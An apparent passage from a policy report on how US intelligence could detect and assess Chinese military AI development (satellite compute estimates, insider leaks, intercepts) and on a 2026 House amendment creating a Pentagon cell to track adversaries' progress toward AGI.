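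Satellites are best at finding large data centres. Analysts can work out how much electricity a site can use by measuring its cooling equipment and power connections. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, it can power about 71,000 chips. If those chips are as good as Nvidia's H100 and run at 40% of their top speed, they can perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If Chinese chips use twice as much electricity for the same work, the figure is about half that. Such estimates can rule out some claims about secret training runs, but the same building could be serving customers or standing half empty.

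A military unit that adapts an existing model may need only 64 chips. These would draw about 90 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a military base, so satellites are almost useless for detecting such projects.

Human sources are better placed to learn what people intend and whether a system works. An engineer could reveal an unreleased model's scores, and an officer could reveal that nobody trusts the targeting software. Large projects are easier to penetrate because more people know about them. If each insider independently has a 1% chance a year of talking to a foreign agency, the chance that at least one of 200 will talk in a year is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). With ten insiders, it is about 10%. The 1% is illustrative, and China's security services work hard to lower the real figure, but large teams would still be more likely to leak than small ones. A secret frontier model is therefore harder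 to hide than a military version of a public model, which needs fewer people.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also relies partly on insiders. Three of its six approaches to verification use features in chips or devices attached to them, and the other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. China would have to consent to the hardware. Whistleblowers under a treaty would also have legal protection, whereas a Chinese engineer who talks to the CIA risks execution.

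Intercepted messages could reveal internal test results, orders to keep a model secret or complaints from the soldiers who have to use it. They are useful because their senders did not write them for foreigners. Engineers still exaggerate to their managers, though, and an agency may collect far more messages than its few technical analysts can understand. A stolen model would be the best evidence, because evaluators could test it like an open-weight one.

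Secret evidence is not always better than public evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. A claim about a secret Chinese model should ideally have support from a source inside the project, an intercepted message and a data centre large enough to train it. Even then, analysts would not learn from secret collection what American companies have, and they could still face pressure from a superior who dislikes the answer.

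### The tracking cell in the House defence bill

Some members of Congress want the Pentagon to have its own team for this work. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed an "analytical cell" to follow the progress of China and other adversaries towards AGI and other advanced AI for military and intelligence use. The cell would work under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, whose office is responsible for getting AI into the American armed forces.

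At least once a year, the cell would write a secret assessment of adversaries' military AI, covering autonomous weapons, command, intelligence analysis, hacking, electronic warfare and information operations. It would keep a secret database of Chinese programmes, listing the leading people, institutions and suppliers behind each one and the date by which it might succeed. It would also judge whether American technology controls are working, recommend countermeasures and look for weaknesses in adversaries' systems.

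The duties suggest what Harrigan thinks is missing. The cell would coordinate with DIA, NSA and the CIA to ensure "timely access" to secret reports, so the Pentagon's AI office may not be getting them quickly. The office would also have to define levels of AGI, partly to guide intelligence collection. That suggests collectors have no agreed description of what they are looking for, which would be a serious gap. But Congress often orders departments to do things they already do, and the agencies may have an undisclosed database of this kind.

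The staffing rules suggest a lack of confidence in the current workforce. At least half of the technical staff working on AGI would need a graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. Staff would spend at least 90 days at a time in leading AI laboratories and companies, and the office would report annually on vacancies, departures and how its pay compares with the private sector's. The exchanges could help with the problem of unknown American models, but they could also make the staff more sympathetic to companies that gain from alarm about China.

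Harrigan's amendment does not require the cell to estimate a lag in months or to compare Chinese and American forces directly, and it provides no money. The specific assessments of Chinese capabilities would go to Congress in a classified annex, so the public might learn nothing from the cell's work, even if it were excellent. The cell would belong to an office that could use a frightening estimate to ask for a larger budget, although that office does not run the export controls the cell would judge.

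The House adopted the amendment, number 153 on the House Rules Committee's list, in July 2026. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* records that it passed by voice vote in a group of 54. The rules allowed 40 minutes of debate for each group, or less than 45 seconds per amendment in this one, so the amendment's adoption is not evidence that members had examined it closely. Another group that passed by voice vote included an order for a Pentagon report on AI-powered attacks and on adversaries' use of AI for surveillance and targeting.

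The House then passed the whole bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The bill was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with a version from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Pentagon will have to set up the cell only if the amendment survives in the final act.
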